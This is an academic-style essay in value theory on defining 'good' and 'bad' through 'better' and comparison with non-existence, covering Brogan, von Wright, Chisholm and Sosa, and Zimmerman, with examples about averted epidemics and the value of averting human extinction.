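# Defining good and bad by comparison with non-existence, and the value of averting catastrophe

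## What it means to compare a thing with its non-existence

Value theory is the branch of philosophy concerned with which things are good or bad, and how good or bad they are. One approach defines a thing as good if its existence is better than its non-existence, and bad if its non-existence is better. This definition raises hard questions about things that never happen and people who never live. Suppose a virus reaches a town of ten thousand, and the health service vaccinates everyone within the week, preventing an epidemic that would have given two thousand people a dangerous fever. Nobody suffers, but is that result good or only not bad?

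The mayor would surely call the absence of fever good news, but could not point to the good thing if a visitor asked to see it. People go to work as they did last month. The next town, which the virus never came near, has also been free of fever every week of its history, and free of every other disease that nobody there caught. If the absence of fever is a good thing, that town has always had an enormous amount of good that nobody noticed. Some philosophers accept this, while others think that goodness has to come from something that actually exists. The disagreement matters in practice because much of what people do about disasters is prevent them, and it is hard to say what prevention is worth without saying what kind of thing it brings about.

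### States of affairs

The vaccinators brought about a state of affairs, *that nobody has the fever*, rather than an object like a vial of vaccine. Philosophers use "state of affairs" for anything that can be the case ("obtain") or fail to be the case. If p is the state of affairs that two thousand people have the fever, then ¬p ("not p") is the state of affairs that they do not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* explains the idea with a pair of dice. The dice can land in thirty-six ways, and two of them add up to eleven, so the chance of an eleven is two in thirty-six. Calculating this means counting all thirty-six ways, although only one comes about on any throw. States of affairs, unlike facts, can likewise be counted and compared whether or not they obtain. The town didn't fall ill, so there is no fact that it did, but there is still the state of affairs that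 it falls ill, which is what the vaccinators prevented.

States of affairs are also a natural candidate for the things that have value. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that what is good or bad is always something one would express with a "that" clause. On his view, justice is not good in itself, but that someone is just may be. Ross himself thought the bearers of value were facts. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa assigned value to states of affairs, but warned that when a state of affairs does not obtain, one would ordinarily say that it *would be* good if it did, not that it is good. Michael Zimmerman used this point to argue for Ross's view. Ralph Wedgwood has made an observation that favors states of affairs, which is that people compare things of which at most one will ever be a fact. For example, John's living to 85 is better than his living to 55 and less good than his living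 to 90 in good health.

Either view works in the case of the town. To say "It is better that nobody has the fever than that two thousand people do" is to compare the actual situation with one that would have been worse.

### Value in itself and value through effects

The vaccination was good because it stopped the fever, and stopping the fever was good probably because it spared someone pain. Such explanations eventually reach something that is good or bad in itself. A thing's intrinsic value is the value it has in itself, apart from its effects. Its extrinsic value is the value it has because of something else to which it is related, most often something it causes. Money is the stock example of a thing with only extrinsic value. Pleasure and pain are the stock examples of things with intrinsic value, although many philosophers would add knowledge, friendship or beauty. G. E. Moore suggested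 testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good.

Extrinsic goods usually lead to intrinsic ones, but prevention need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of taking an aspirin that keeps a headache from starting. Even if nothing intrinsically good or bad ever follows, one may still say that taking the aspirin was good as a means. The same is true of the vaccination campaign that prevents the epidemic. We can therefore be sure that the act of prevention was good while remaining unsure whether its result is.

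We also can't calculate the value of the fever's absence from the badness of the fever by simple arithmetic. Suppose John's being pleased has an intrinsic value of 10 and Jane's being displeased has a value of −20. It seems reasonable to give the two together a value of −10. But addition can't give us the value of John's *not* being pleased, because there are no component values to add. Zimmerman concludes that negative states of this sort have no intrinsic value, while other philosophers have proposed rules that derive their value without adding.

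"Better" has intrinsic and extrinsic senses too. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan distinguished three senses. A is *intrinsically* better than B when A alone is better than B alone, *extrinsically* better when A's effects are better than B's, and *completely* better when A together with its effects is better than B together with its effects. A sore arm from the needle is intrinsically worse than no sore arm, a comparison that leaves out the sore arm's causes and effects. When these are included, the needle, the sore arm and no epidemic are together better than no needle and two thousand fevers. The puzzle about the town concerns intrinsic value, because everyone already agrees about this combined comparison.

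### "Good" takes one thing, "better" takes two

"Good" and "bad" are one-place words, which means they apply to a single thing, as in *this is good*. "Better" and "worse" are two-place words, so a sentence that uses them must mention or imply a second thing. The two are converses, so if A is better than B, then B is worse than A. Philosophers call the relation that "better" expresses betterness.

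Something can be better than an alternative without being good. A sprained ankle, for example, is better than a broken leg, but it isn't good. Nobody in the town disputes that no fever is better than fever, but people can dispute whether the absence of fever is good.

How much is left to dispute depends on how "good" relates to "better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) compares the pair with "tall" and "taller". Someone is tall if she is taller than a standard supplied by the context, and perhaps a thing is good if it is better than some standard. Broome (1993) defends this view in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. Broome argues that the obvious standard for an action or event is what would otherwise have happened, and for a proposition it is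 the proposition's negation. By that standard the town's result is good, since it is better than its negation. But many moral philosophers believe that a complete list of what is better than what would still omit something important, namely what is good. On their view, the comparison doesn't settle whether the mayor's news is good.

A thing can be good for someone without being good. If John is a villain, his excellent health is good for him, but one might still think it bad that he has it. Likewise, a thing can be better for someone without being better, and this distinction matters a great deal when the comparison involves a person who might not have existed.

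### Three comparisons with non-existence

People use the language of non-existence for at least three different comparisons.

To compare a thing with its non-existence is to compare a state of affairs with its absence. For example, we can compare Anna having a migraine with Anna not having one. Hardly anyone doubts that not having one is better, and in ordinary cases like this, the person exists either way.

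Another comparison is between a person's life and that person's never existing. For example, a couple might know that any child they have will inherit a painful illness, but expect the child to be happy most of the time. Would it be better for the child to have this life than never to exist? Philosophers disagree about whether such a comparison is possible. It is easy to confuse with the more familiar question of whether a sick person's life is still worth living. That question is about someone who already exists and, as Broome observes, usually involves comparing a life that ends now with a longer one.

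The remaining comparison is between an inhabited world and an empty one. Schopenhauer thought it would have been much better if the sun had been as unable to produce life on the earth as on the moon. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) distinguishes that thought from the question of whether humanity should survive. Schopenhauer imagines a world that never contains anything of value or disvalue, whereas the question about survival compares worlds that share our past and differ in whether humans die out by some future date. A world without humans also need not be empty. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other animals, because pathogens spread less readily between distantly related species.

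Settling one of these comparisons does not settle the next, as Anna's migraine shows. "Anna has a migraine" is false if she takes her pill in time, and also false if her parents never met. Someone who feels certain that no migraine is better than a migraine has almost surely been picturing the pill, and that certainty does not support the claim that Anna would have been better off never existing. On one common account, a state of affairs has the people it concerns as constituents. If Anna never existed, there would then be no such state of affairs as Anna's having a migraine, not even one that fails to obtain, so the second situation would lack something the comparison needs.

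Moving from what is better for a person to which world is better requires an extra premise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, state the usual one, the Person Affecting Restriction: an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one individual in one of the two outcomes. Suppose we accept this premise but deny that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Now suppose we can fill the future with people who have excellent lives, or with an equal number of *different* people who have hellish lives, and the choice makes no difference to anyone alive today. The future people each exist in only one of the outcomes, so neither outcome is better or worse for them. The blissful future is therefore no better than the hellish one, which is very hard to believe. Most philosophers who see the problem give up the restriction.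 Broome and Derek Parfit, for instance, deny that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but do not accept that this settles which world is better.

Some reasons to prefer an inhabited world also don't depend on anyone's interest in being born. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The more familiar one is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. The philosopher Fanciullo describes this as valuing humanity as one might value wonders of nature or great works of art. Someone could hold this second view without having an opinion on whether being born is a benefit.

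The reverse combination is just as coherent. A person might think that almost every human life is good for the person living it and still believe that the world would be better without us, because of what we do to other animals. Mogensen expects people with that concern to be especially likely to doubt that extinction would be bad. Even someone who shares Schopenhauer's preference for a lifeless earth need not think that a particular concert, in a world that already has people, would be better cancelled.

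### Suffering that is present and good that is missing

Some catastrophes are bad because they contain bad things. A famine is terrible because people starve, and the two thousand fevers would have been terrible because of what each patient went through. Extinction is different, though this is easy to miss because we usually picture it with many deaths. It could also happen without mass suffering, if every couple on earth freely decided to have no children and the last generation grew old in comfort. If this outcome would still be bad, it must be because of what would be missing: the people who would have come later, and whatever would have been good in their lives or in humanity's survival.

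Something similar holds when humanity ends violently. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. So those who find extinction uniquely terrible cannot have only the deaths in mind; extinction is different because nobody is left afterwards.

An event can be bad for someone by giving her bad experiences or by depriving her of good ones. Actual disasters usually do both. A deadly epidemic causes fever and also takes away the years its victims would have had. For Broome, death is bad because it deprives us of good experiences, and he illustrates this kind of harm with a lottery. You win, but a computer glitch keeps you from ever finding out, and the prize never arrives. If the prize would have given you pleasure, the glitch is bad for you even though you feel nothing, and this is so even if only pleasure and pain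 matter. The ticket-holder exists and loses something, but the people who would have been born after an extinction never exist, so it is far from obvious that they lose anything. Whether the absence of their lives is bad depends on the comparisons of lives and of worlds.

Averting mass suffering removes something bad without necessarily adding anything good. A vaccination campaign that prevents a fever in a town, for example, need not bring any new good thing into the town. Averting extinction allows people to go on existing, with their friendships and their music. If "good" means only "better than what would otherwise have happened", both achievements can count as good, provided that the continued human future is better than extinction. If goodness requires something good to exist, preventing the fever is good only as a means, whereas preventing extinction may lead to things that are good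 in themselves.

Averting catastrophe may also lead to much misery, because the human future it preserves would include suffering, from toothaches to wars. In his last discussion of whether all this will be worth it, Parfit leaned towards yes, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

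## Good as better than non-existence: Brogan's definition

The idea that a good thing is one whose existence is better than its non-existence goes back to Albert Brogan, a philosopher at the University of Texas, who published it in 1919. Most writers on ethics at the time assumed that goodness was the basic idea in value theory. Brogan instead left "better" undefined and tried to define all other value words in terms of it, so that every fact about value would be a fact about what is better than what.

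### Defining the other words from "better"

Brogan uses "better" to mean intrinsically better, and he treats "worse" as its converse. He notes that people tend to say "better" when comparing two good things and "worse" when comparing two bad ones, but he attributes this to habits of speech. He admits that he could equally have started from "worse"; he chose "better" because human beings dislike looking on the dark side.

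The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "better", as Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) notes in *Detaching Betterness From Value*. In the first, the converse of "better" is "worse". In the second, "better" means "good to a higher degree", and its converse is "less good". Brogan has to mean the first sense, because the second already contains "good", the word he wants to define.

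Two things are equal in value when neither is better than the other, provided both are on the value scale. To be on the scale, a thing must be better or worse than something. Without this proviso, the number 12 would be equal in value to a toothache, because neither is better. In a later paper, *Urban's Axiological System*, Brogan asked whether 12 has positive value and 13 negative value, and suggested that numbers are not on the scale.

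The main definitions are then short:

- A is good if the existence of A is better than the non-existence of A.
- A is bad if the non-existence of A is better than the existence of A.
- A is indifferent if its existence is on the value scale and equal in value to its non-existence.

Strictly, what is good or bad is the fact that A exists.

G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined. Brogan defines it using "better", but he stays close to Moore's view by leaving open whether anyone could define "better" without using other value words. He also thinks he has settled an old question about how good and bad are related, since on his account both depend on "better" and neither depends on the other.

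### Why not start from "good"?

If we take "good" as basic, we have trouble defining "bad" and "better". "Bad" can't mean "not good", because indifferent things aren't good either. It might mean "the opposite of good", but the only clear meaning Brogan finds in "opposite" is the logician's notion of a converse, which applies to relations and so reintroduces "better". Defining "better" as "more good" fails for a similar reason, because it assumes that goodness comes in degrees, and ranking things by degree of goodness already means saying which is better.

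Taking both "good" and "bad" as basic gets us further. We can then say that A is better than B if A is good and B is indifferent or bad, or if A is indifferent and B is bad. But this doesn't let us compare two good things, such as a superb concert and a decent one, or two bad things. Brogan refuses to fill this gap by starting from the claim that two goods together are better than one of them alone, citing Moore's principle of organic unities. On that principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so adding something good may not make the whole better.

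Later logicians found a way around part of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a proposal by Johan van Benthem that makes goodness relative to a set of alternatives. The superb concert is better than the decent one if, *among those two*, the superb one is good and the decent one isn't. A parallel definition makes x better than y if, among those two, y is bad and x isn't. The definitions disagree when x is good and y is neither good nor bad, because x is then better only by the first. Hansson and Liu (2014) therefore proposed that satisfying either one is enough. Brogan could answer that "good among these two" is already a comparison, which seems right.

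One could also treat "good", "bad" and "better" as three separate basic ideas, but Brogan objects that we could then never explain why a good thing is always better than a bad one. He says his definitions make this easy to explain, but they are not enough by themselves. If A is good and B is bad, they imply that A is better than not-A and that not-B is better than B. To conclude that A is better than B, we also need to know that not-A is at least as good as not-B.

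Brogan had a premise that fills the gap. He had presented his theory to the American Philosophical Association in December 1914, and the *Abstract of "The Logical Analysis of Intrinsic Value"* lists six postulates about "better". According to the last, all facts about non-existence are equal in value. Given this, A is better than not-A, which is equal to not-B, which is better than B. So his theory depends heavily on this postulate, which he left to be proved in an article after the 1919 paper.

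### The formal version and its symmetry

Logicians now usually state the definition without that claim. Writing "≻" for "is better than", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brogan with these two formulas:

p is good if and only if p ≻ ¬p.

p is bad if and only if ¬p ≻ p.

This is the negation-related definition of good and bad. Here p can be any state of affairs, including an absence, and a symmetry follows at once:

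1. If p is bad, then ¬p ≻ p. Since p is equivalent to ¬¬p, it follows that ¬p ≻ ¬¬p, so ¬p is good.
2. If p is good, then p ≻ ¬p. By the same equivalence, ¬¬p ≻ ¬p, so ¬p is bad.

The derivation assumes only that we may replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one, which is standard in this branch of logic. It follows that the absence of every harm is a good and the absence of every benefit is an evil. The town that escaped the fever enjoys a good, and if it has no orchestra, and an orchestra would be good, it suffers an evil as well. (David Benatar's argument against having children depends on accepting the claim about harms while rejecting much of the claim about benefits.)

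Brogan did not accept the symmetry. In the 1919 paper, he writes that "all of the negative or non-existential facts in the value scale are indifferent", so only positive facts can be good or bad. For example, Anna's migraine might have a value of −10 and a concert she would enjoy a value of +10, while the absence of each has a value of 0.

| State of affairs | Value | Negation-related definition | Brogan in 1919 |
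|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has a migraine | −10 | bad | bad |
| Anna has no migraine | 0 | good | indifferent |
| Anna enjoys the concert | +10 | good | good |
| Anna does not enjoy the concert | 0 | bad | indifferent |

Both versions rank all four states in the same order. But on the negation-related definition, one state with a value of 0 is good and another with the same value is bad. This would be absurd if "good" measured how much value something has, but it makes sense if "good" means only that something is better than its own negation. Similarly, a bank balance of zero is good news for someone who was in debt and bad news for someone who was rich. The definition depends only on which of the two values is higher. If the migraine had a value of 40 and its absence 50, the migraine would still be bad and its absence good.

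### Brogan's missing proof

To block the symmetry, Brogan needs a separate definition of "indifferent" for negative facts. By the ordinary definition, the absence of a migraine would be indifferent only if it were equal in value to the migraine, but it is plainly better. So he calls a non-existence indifferent when it is equal in value to the non-existence of anything else. Since he holds that all negative facts on the scale are equal in value, they are all indifferent. Brogan therefore assumes the difference between pains and their absences rather than deriving it from his analysis of "better".

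In a footnote, Brogan supports the assumption by asking readers whether they ever judge a negative fact to be *intrinsically* good or bad. His examples are that A does not like B and that no one likes B. These work fairly well, because what seems bad about nobody liking B is the loneliness B feels, and Brogan allows that negative facts can be good or bad through their effects. But after a train crash people say it is good that nobody was hurt, and they don't seem to be thinking of effects. Brogan would presumably reply that they mean it would have been worse if someone had been hurt. That may be right, but then his question can't settle the matter, because a person who uses "good" in this comparative way will answer yes.

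In the same footnote, Brogan promises a proof "at length in a future article", but *Urban's Axiological System* does not contain it. There he argues against W. M. Urban's view that everything with value is either positive or negative. He offers the non-existence of an evil as a counterexample, since it is better than the evil yet neither good nor bad. He calls it "clear" that bare non-existence is never intrinsically good or bad. He also corrects Urban for misquoting him as claiming that facts about non-existence are neither better nor worse. He had meant that they are neither better nor worse *than one another*, which still allows the absence of pain to be better than pain.

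Brogan's *Objective Pluralism in the Theory of Value*, a talk he gave in March 1921 and published ten years later, also omits the proof. It builds the scale outward from the class of indifferent things, with goods above and bads below, and a note announces a forthcoming book on comparative value. A. N. Marquis Co.'s biographical entry, *Albert Perley Brogan*, lists 22 years as dean of the graduate school and contributions to three journals, but no book.

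### Telling positive facts from negative ones

Even with a proof, Brogan would need a way to tell which facts are negative. Grammar is a poor guide, since "blind" describes a lack without using a negative word. Brogan's 1914 abstract gives a more exact criterion, on which every fact on the value scale is either the fact that something has a certain quality or the fact that nothing has it. "Nobody in the town has the fever" is then clearly negative. But so is "everyone in the town is well", because it is equivalent to "there is nobody in the town who is not well". Adding the population figure could therefore turn an indifferent fact into a good one, since "there are ten thousand people in the town who are well" is positive.

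Brogan might reply that being well is only a lack of illness. His example of A not liking B suggests this reply, since he counts A's not liking B as negative even though A exists. But this reply would require us to sort qualities, as well as facts, into positive and negative.

Von Wright observes in his chapter *The Good of Man* that health and well-being mainly suggest the absence of illness and suffering, whereas happiness suggests a surplus of agreeable things. He criticises ascetics who try to become happy by getting rid of all their desires. A man with no desires would escape the misery of frustrated ones, but he would not necessarily be happy. Happiness and unhappiness are contraries, so a person can't have both but can lack both, and happiness must therefore be more than the absence of unhappiness.

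If health is only the absence of illness, Brogan has to call it intrinsically indifferent, though still valuable for what it lets people do. This is easier to accept than it sounds, as many people value health mostly for that reason. But someone who has just recovered from a long illness may also enjoy being hungry again and climbing the stairs without effort. Those enjoyments are positive, so Brogan can call them good. "Health" can refer to the absence of illness or to these enjoyments, so we can't tell whether it is good in itself until we know which is meant.

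Peace is similar. An uninhabited island has no war, but it also has none of the trade and marriages that can link two neighbouring countries. On Brogan's view the absence of war is indifferent, while the trade and marriages can be good. It is less clear what he should say about feeling safe, which could be a feeling in its own right or only the absence of fear.

Human extinction looks like an easy case for Brogan's definition, because "there are no human beings" is plainly a fact of non-existence and therefore indifferent. If the lives people would otherwise have lived have a total value of +1,000 and their absence has a value of 0, extinction is much worse than survival but not bad. If those lives would have been hellish, with a total of −1,000, extinction is much better than survival but not good.

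On Brogan's definition, the emptiness left by extinction would not be an evil. Some readers will take this as a refutation, since they think extinction would be one of the worst things that could happen. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Brogan holds that right and wrong depend on betterness rather than on goodness or badness. In his view, anyone who knowingly leaves the whole universe intrinsically worse than it could have been acts wrongly. Knowingly causing extinction in place of a thousand units of good life would therefore be wrong.

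The negation-related definition has trouble with extinction too. Under this definition, extinction is bad if it is worse than its negation, but its negation is only that there are human beings, which is true in both the +1,000 future and the −1,000 one. Zimmerman (1983) discusses a smaller case of this kind in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*. If the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, then "Jones is pleased to intensity 20" has no definite value, because it leaves out how long the pleasure lasts. "There are human beings" leaves out far more, so to apply the definition we would first have to say what kind of survival we have in mind.

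### Von Wright's use of the definition

Von Wright adopted a version of the definition in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), which set out one of the first complete systems of preference logic. He calls a state of affairs good for a person at a time if that person unconditionally prefers it to its negation, as Nowak (1973) reports in *Dobro i zło w świetle logiki preferencji* ("Good and evil in the light of the logic of preference"). This version depends on what someone prefers, whereas Brogan thought betterness was objective and people could be mistaken about it. Von Wright's version also isn't restricted to positive facts, so the symmetry returns. If Anna prefers having no migraine to having one, then not having one is good for her.

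Nowak objects with the case of a condemned man who must die either by hanging or by prolonged torture, and who prefers hanging. Not being hanged would mean being tortured to death, so he prefers being hanged to not being hanged. The definition therefore implies that hanging is good for him, but he would surely disagree.

Von Wright can answer this objection if the comparison holds everything else fixed, as it does in his later work. The comparison is then between a world in which the man is hanged and one that differs only in that he isn't, with no torture added. The man prefers not to be hanged, so hanging is bad. Brogan can give much the same answer, because he compares the hanging with its mere non-existence and ignores whatever would have taken its place. The objection works against anyone who compares an event with what would otherwise have happened, which is the standard Broome favours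 for events.

Von Wright (1972) nevertheless gave up the definition in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, conceding that it conflicts with "several deep-rooted axiological intuitions", that is, intuitions about value. He suggests comparing states of affairs with a state or world that has no value, an idea he develops from Moore's remarks about an "empty" world. If that world has a value of 0, Anna's migraine is below 0 and her concert is above 0. The absence of either is at 0, so it is neither good nor bad. Brogan had reached the same verdicts in 1919, but von Wright no longer needs to say which facts are negative. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa had proposed a similar comparison in 1966, but with an indifferent state of affairs instead of an empty world.

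## Good as better than something indifferent: Chisholm and Sosa

The American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa set out this approach in a short 1966 paper, *On the Logic of "Intrinsically Better"*. Like Brogan, they leave "better" undefined and use it to define the other value words. But they reject defining a good thing as one better than its negation, because that makes too many things good. Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, counts their paper and von Wright's 1963 book as the high point of the attempt to build a logic of intrinsic value. He adds that their view that states of affairs are what has value is still dominant.

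### Too many goods

Chisholm and Sosa objected to the negation-related definition with a case like this one. The state of affairs that there are no unhappy lighthouse keepers is better than its negation, so the definition makes it good. Yet it doesn't seem good in itself. It would obtain if every lighthouse keeper were happy, but also if all lighthouses ran automatically and had no keepers. In the second case, something bad is missing but nothing good has taken its place.

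The objection gets stronger when we count the goods this definition implies. On the negation-related definition, the non-occurrence of each torture is a separate good. If an hour on the rack counts as one torture, a town of ten thousand people where nobody is on the rack has 240,000 of these goods every day. Including thumbscrews doubles the number. The absence of torture on the moon also counts as good.

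A defender of the definition can reply that "good" here means only "better than its negation", which leaves open how much each good is worth. If the absence of a pain has a value of 0, so do 240,000 such absences together. By the same definition, the moon also has evils, such as the absence of anyone enjoying a concert. I think this reply works, but it makes a list of goods much less informative, since a place could have millions of goods and nothing of any value.

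Someone who gives each averted torture a positive value cannot give this reply, because the total would grow with every new torture we thought of. It would also be unclear what to count, since "nobody is tortured today" already includes "Anna is not tortured today". Tucker notes that Fred Feldman uses worries about double-counting to argue for separating basic bearers of value from non-basic ones. That distinction might keep us from counting both the general absence of torture and the absence of Anna's, but there could still be one basic absence for each person and each torture.

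### The five definitions

Chisholm and Sosa avoid this result by comparing a state of affairs with something indifferent instead of with its own negation. Their definitions, which Zimmerman lists in order, use only "intrinsically better" and the words already defined:

1. p has *the same value* as q if and only if neither is better than the other.
2. p is *indifferent* if and only if it has the same value as ¬p.
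3. p is *neutral* if and only if it has the same value as some indifferent state of affairs.
4. p is *good* if and only if it is better than some indifferent state of affairs.
5. p is *bad* if and only if some indifferent state of affairs is better than it.

The fourth is the indifference-related definition of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it as follows: p is good if and only if there is a q such that p ≻ q ∼ ¬q, where "∼" means "has the same value as".

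A plausible example of something indifferent is that there are stones. Stones are useful for building, but a world with stones seems in itself neither better nor worse than a world without them. So we can give "there are stones" and "there are no stones" a value of 0 each. Anna's migraine has a value of −10, as before, and her not having one has a value of 0. Her not having a migraine is better than her having one, so it isn't indifferent. But it is neutral, because it has the same value as something indifferent, such as there being stones. Every indifferent state is also neutral, since it has the same value as itself.

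| State of affairs | Value | Value of its negation | Negation-related definition | Chisholm and Sosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna enjoys the concert | +10 | 0 | good | good |
| Anna does not enjoy the concert | 0 | +10 | bad | neutral |
| Anna has a migraine | −10 | 0 | bad | bad |
| Anna has no migraine | 0 | −10 | good | neutral |
| There are stones | 0 | 0 | indifferent | indifferent, and so neutral |

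The definitions disagree only about the two absences. On Chisholm and Sosa's account, the absence of each of the 240,000 tortures is a neutral state, as is the absence of concerts on the moon.

However, the five definitions don't by themselves put absences at 0. If Anna's not having a migraine had a value of 5, it would be better than there being stones, and therefore good. Chisholm needs the further principle that the negation of any good or bad state of affairs is neutral, which Kawalec lists among his assumptions in *Metaetyka czy prolegomena do teodycei?* ("Metaethics or prolegomena to theodicy?"). In 1983 Zimmerman thought this principle seemed right, at least for the negations of good states. He warned against confusing Smith's not being enormously pleased with Smith's being enormously displeased.

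The principle serves much the same purpose as Brogan's postulate that all facts of non-existence are equal in value, and it is just as much an extra assumption. But it is easier to apply, because Chisholm doesn't have to decide, as Brogan does, whether "everyone in the town is well" is a positive or a negative fact. He only has to ask whether its negation, that someone in the town is ill, is bad. If it is, then everyone's being well is neutral, however we phrase it.

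Removing a bad thing can mean losing something good, even if the absence of the bad thing is neutral. Kawalec describes Chisholm's example of a man thinking about an act of his own that seems wrong to him. The thinking is neutral and his disgust at the act is bad in itself, but together they make up his condemnation of a wrong act, which Chisholm considers good. This whole is one of Moore's organic unities. Removing the disgust would replace something bad with a neutral absence, but it would also destroy the good whole.

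### Why good things are better than things that are not good

Chisholm and Sosa derive the theorem that if p is good and q is not good, then p is better than q. This seemingly obvious claim is false on the negation-related definition, by which Anna's having no migraine is good and there being stones is not, although both have a value of 0.

The proof uses an axiom about "better": if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r. Height works the same way. If Tom is no taller than Ruth, and Ruth is no taller than Sam, then Tom is no taller than Sam. With this axiom, the theorem takes four steps:

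1. Suppose p is good and q is not.
2. Since p is good, there is some indifferent state r such that p is better than r.
3. Since q is not good, it is not better than any indifferent state, so q is not better than r.
4. If p were not better than q, the axiom and step 3 would imply that p is not better than r, which contradicts step 2. So p is better than q.

A parallel argument shows that whatever is not bad is better than whatever is bad. All good things therefore rank above all neutral things, and all neutral things above all bad ones. Brogan needed his postulate about non-existence to show even that good things are better than bad ones. (Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, uses the theorem against Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm.)

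For this ordering to make sense, all indifferent states must have the same value. If there being stones were indifferent with a value of 0 and there being clouds were indifferent with a value of 5, a state with a value of 3 would be both good and bad, because it would be better than the first and worse than the second.

### Is anything indifferent?

The definitions of "good", "bad" and "neutral" all require an indifferent state to compare things with. Zimmerman points out that the definitions don't guarantee that there is one. If every state of affairs were better or worse than its negation, nothing would be good, bad or neutral, no matter how much better Anna's concert was than her migraine.

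Chisholm and Sosa knew this, and tried to prove from other assumptions that something indifferent exists. Zimmerman can't use two of those assumptions because of his own theory, so he just assumes the conclusion, which he finds unproblematic. Most people will probably grant it once they think about stones. But someone might believe that everything that exists, including stones, is good to some small degree. It would be odd if this person had to show that something is indifferent before calling anything good. Johan Gustafsson raises a more general version of this worry in a later paper. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that any definition of the indifference point in terms of "better" rules out some reasonable theories of value.

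### Can we rank any two states?

By the first definition, two states have the same value whenever neither is better. This doesn't allow for states that we can't rank against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who can't decide which she would rather lose, the Giza pyramids or the giant panda as a species. She may be able to rank the two losses if she learns more or thinks harder. But they may be so different that no amount of thought would let her rank them.

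A small change to the example shows why this isn't the same as equality. Suppose someone carries one fine statue out of the pyramids before they fall. Losing the pyramids but saving the statue is better than losing both. So if losing the pyramids were exactly as bad as losing the panda, losing the pyramids but saving the statue would be better than losing the panda. But anyone who couldn't choose between the two losses before probably still can't.

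The same case is a counterexample to the axiom behind the theorem. Let p be the loss of the pyramids with the statue saved, q the extinction of the panda, and r the loss of the pyramids with the statue inside. Then p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, but p is better than r. Without the axiom, there could be no way to rank a good state against one that isn't good, and the theorem would fail.

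Bradley accepts that the definitions would need refinement to allow for such cases. Logicians have built models without a complete ranking, and *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (Gustafsson 2020) adds "undistinguishedness" to good, bad and neutral. So meeting this objection requires a more complicated theory, but the objection doesn't show that it was a mistake to compare things with something indifferent.

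### States of affairs with no value

The definitions also place every state of affairs somewhere on the scale of value. Chisholm and Sosa need this because a state that was neither better nor worse than anything would have the same value as everything, including both Anna's concert and her migraine. The axiom would then imply that the concert is not better than the migraine.

Zimmerman doubts this. One of his examples is "Smith is pleased". Many philosophers think it is bad to take pleasure in another person's pain, so if Smith is pleased at Jones's pain, that may be bad. This makes it hard to say what value Smith's being pleased has when we leave out what he is pleased about. "Smith knows something" raises a similar problem, because it might be good that Smith knows that promises ought to be kept, and neutral that he knows that Elm Street runs into Oak Street.

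His most telling example involves a state of affairs with "or" in it. Suppose that there being stones has a value of 0, and that Smith's feeling an extraordinary pleasure has a value of 1,000,000. The value of *there being stones or Smith's feeling that pleasure* can't be the average, 500,000, because this state obtains whenever there are stones, and the existence of stones doesn't bring about anything so wonderful. Chisholm therefore calls the state neutral. But he also has to call it neutral that there are stones *and* Smith does not feel the pleasure. Giving both states a value of 0 hides a difference between them, since if we could bring about one of the two, it would surely be reasonable to choose the first, which leaves Smith some chance of the pleasure.

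Zimmerman's solution is to let some states have no value, not even zero. He calls them evaluatively incomplete. He keeps definitions 2 to 5 and the assumption that something is indifferent, but adds a definition and changes the first one:

- p *has value* if and only if it is better or worse than some state of affairs.
- p has *the same value* as q if and only if both have value and neither is better than the other.

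This restores a condition that Brogan had included in 1919, when he required things of equal value to be on the value scale.

A state with no value of its own can still have what Zimmerman calls derivative value, which it gets from a more complete state that makes it obtain. For example, if a pleasure's value is its intensity times its duration, "Smith is pleased to intensity 10" has no value of its own. But its derivative value on a given occasion is 50 if the pleasure lasts 5 units of time, and 200 if it lasts 20. This explains the choice about the stones. "There are stones or Smith feels the pleasure" has no value of its own, but it may have a very high derivative value if we bring it about.

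The drawback is that the axiom and the theorem now hold only among states that have value. A good state is better than any state that has a value but isn't good, but it isn't better than a state with no value. Chisholm told Zimmerman that he was inclined to accept the unrestricted version. Zimmerman replied that it seems odd to say that a hot stove is warmer than the number 2, even though the number 2 isn't hot.

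Zimmerman also admits that his definition of having value has an awkward consequence. If one state has value, some other state must have a different value, so it is impossible for everything to be equally good. He suggests we could avoid this by taking "has value" as a second basic idea alongside "better". That seems sensible, but it would mean giving up the attempt to define every value word from "better" alone.

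He did not claim to prove that any state of affairs lacks value, only that the definitions should not rule it out. In 1983 he was willing to give the absence of a pleasure a value of 0, but he later concluded that such absences have no intrinsic value at all. Under his 1983 definitions, only things with value can be better or worse than one another, so the later view implies that Anna's enjoying the concert is not intrinsically better than her not enjoying it. If the absence of pain also has no value, then a town without fever is not intrinsically better off for lacking it.

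That is hard to accept, since the comparison between fever and no fever was the one point everybody agreed on. Zimmerman could answer that we are comparing fuller states of affairs. "Nobody in the town has the fever" is true both when ten thousand people are healthy and when the fever has killed them all. We prefer it to an epidemic because we imagine the healthy town.

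## Whether goodness can be reduced to betterness at all

Brogan, Chisholm and Sosa all assumed that we can define "good" in terms of "better", and disagreed only about how. Broome's 1993 paper defends that assumption and then uses it to explain why death is bad.

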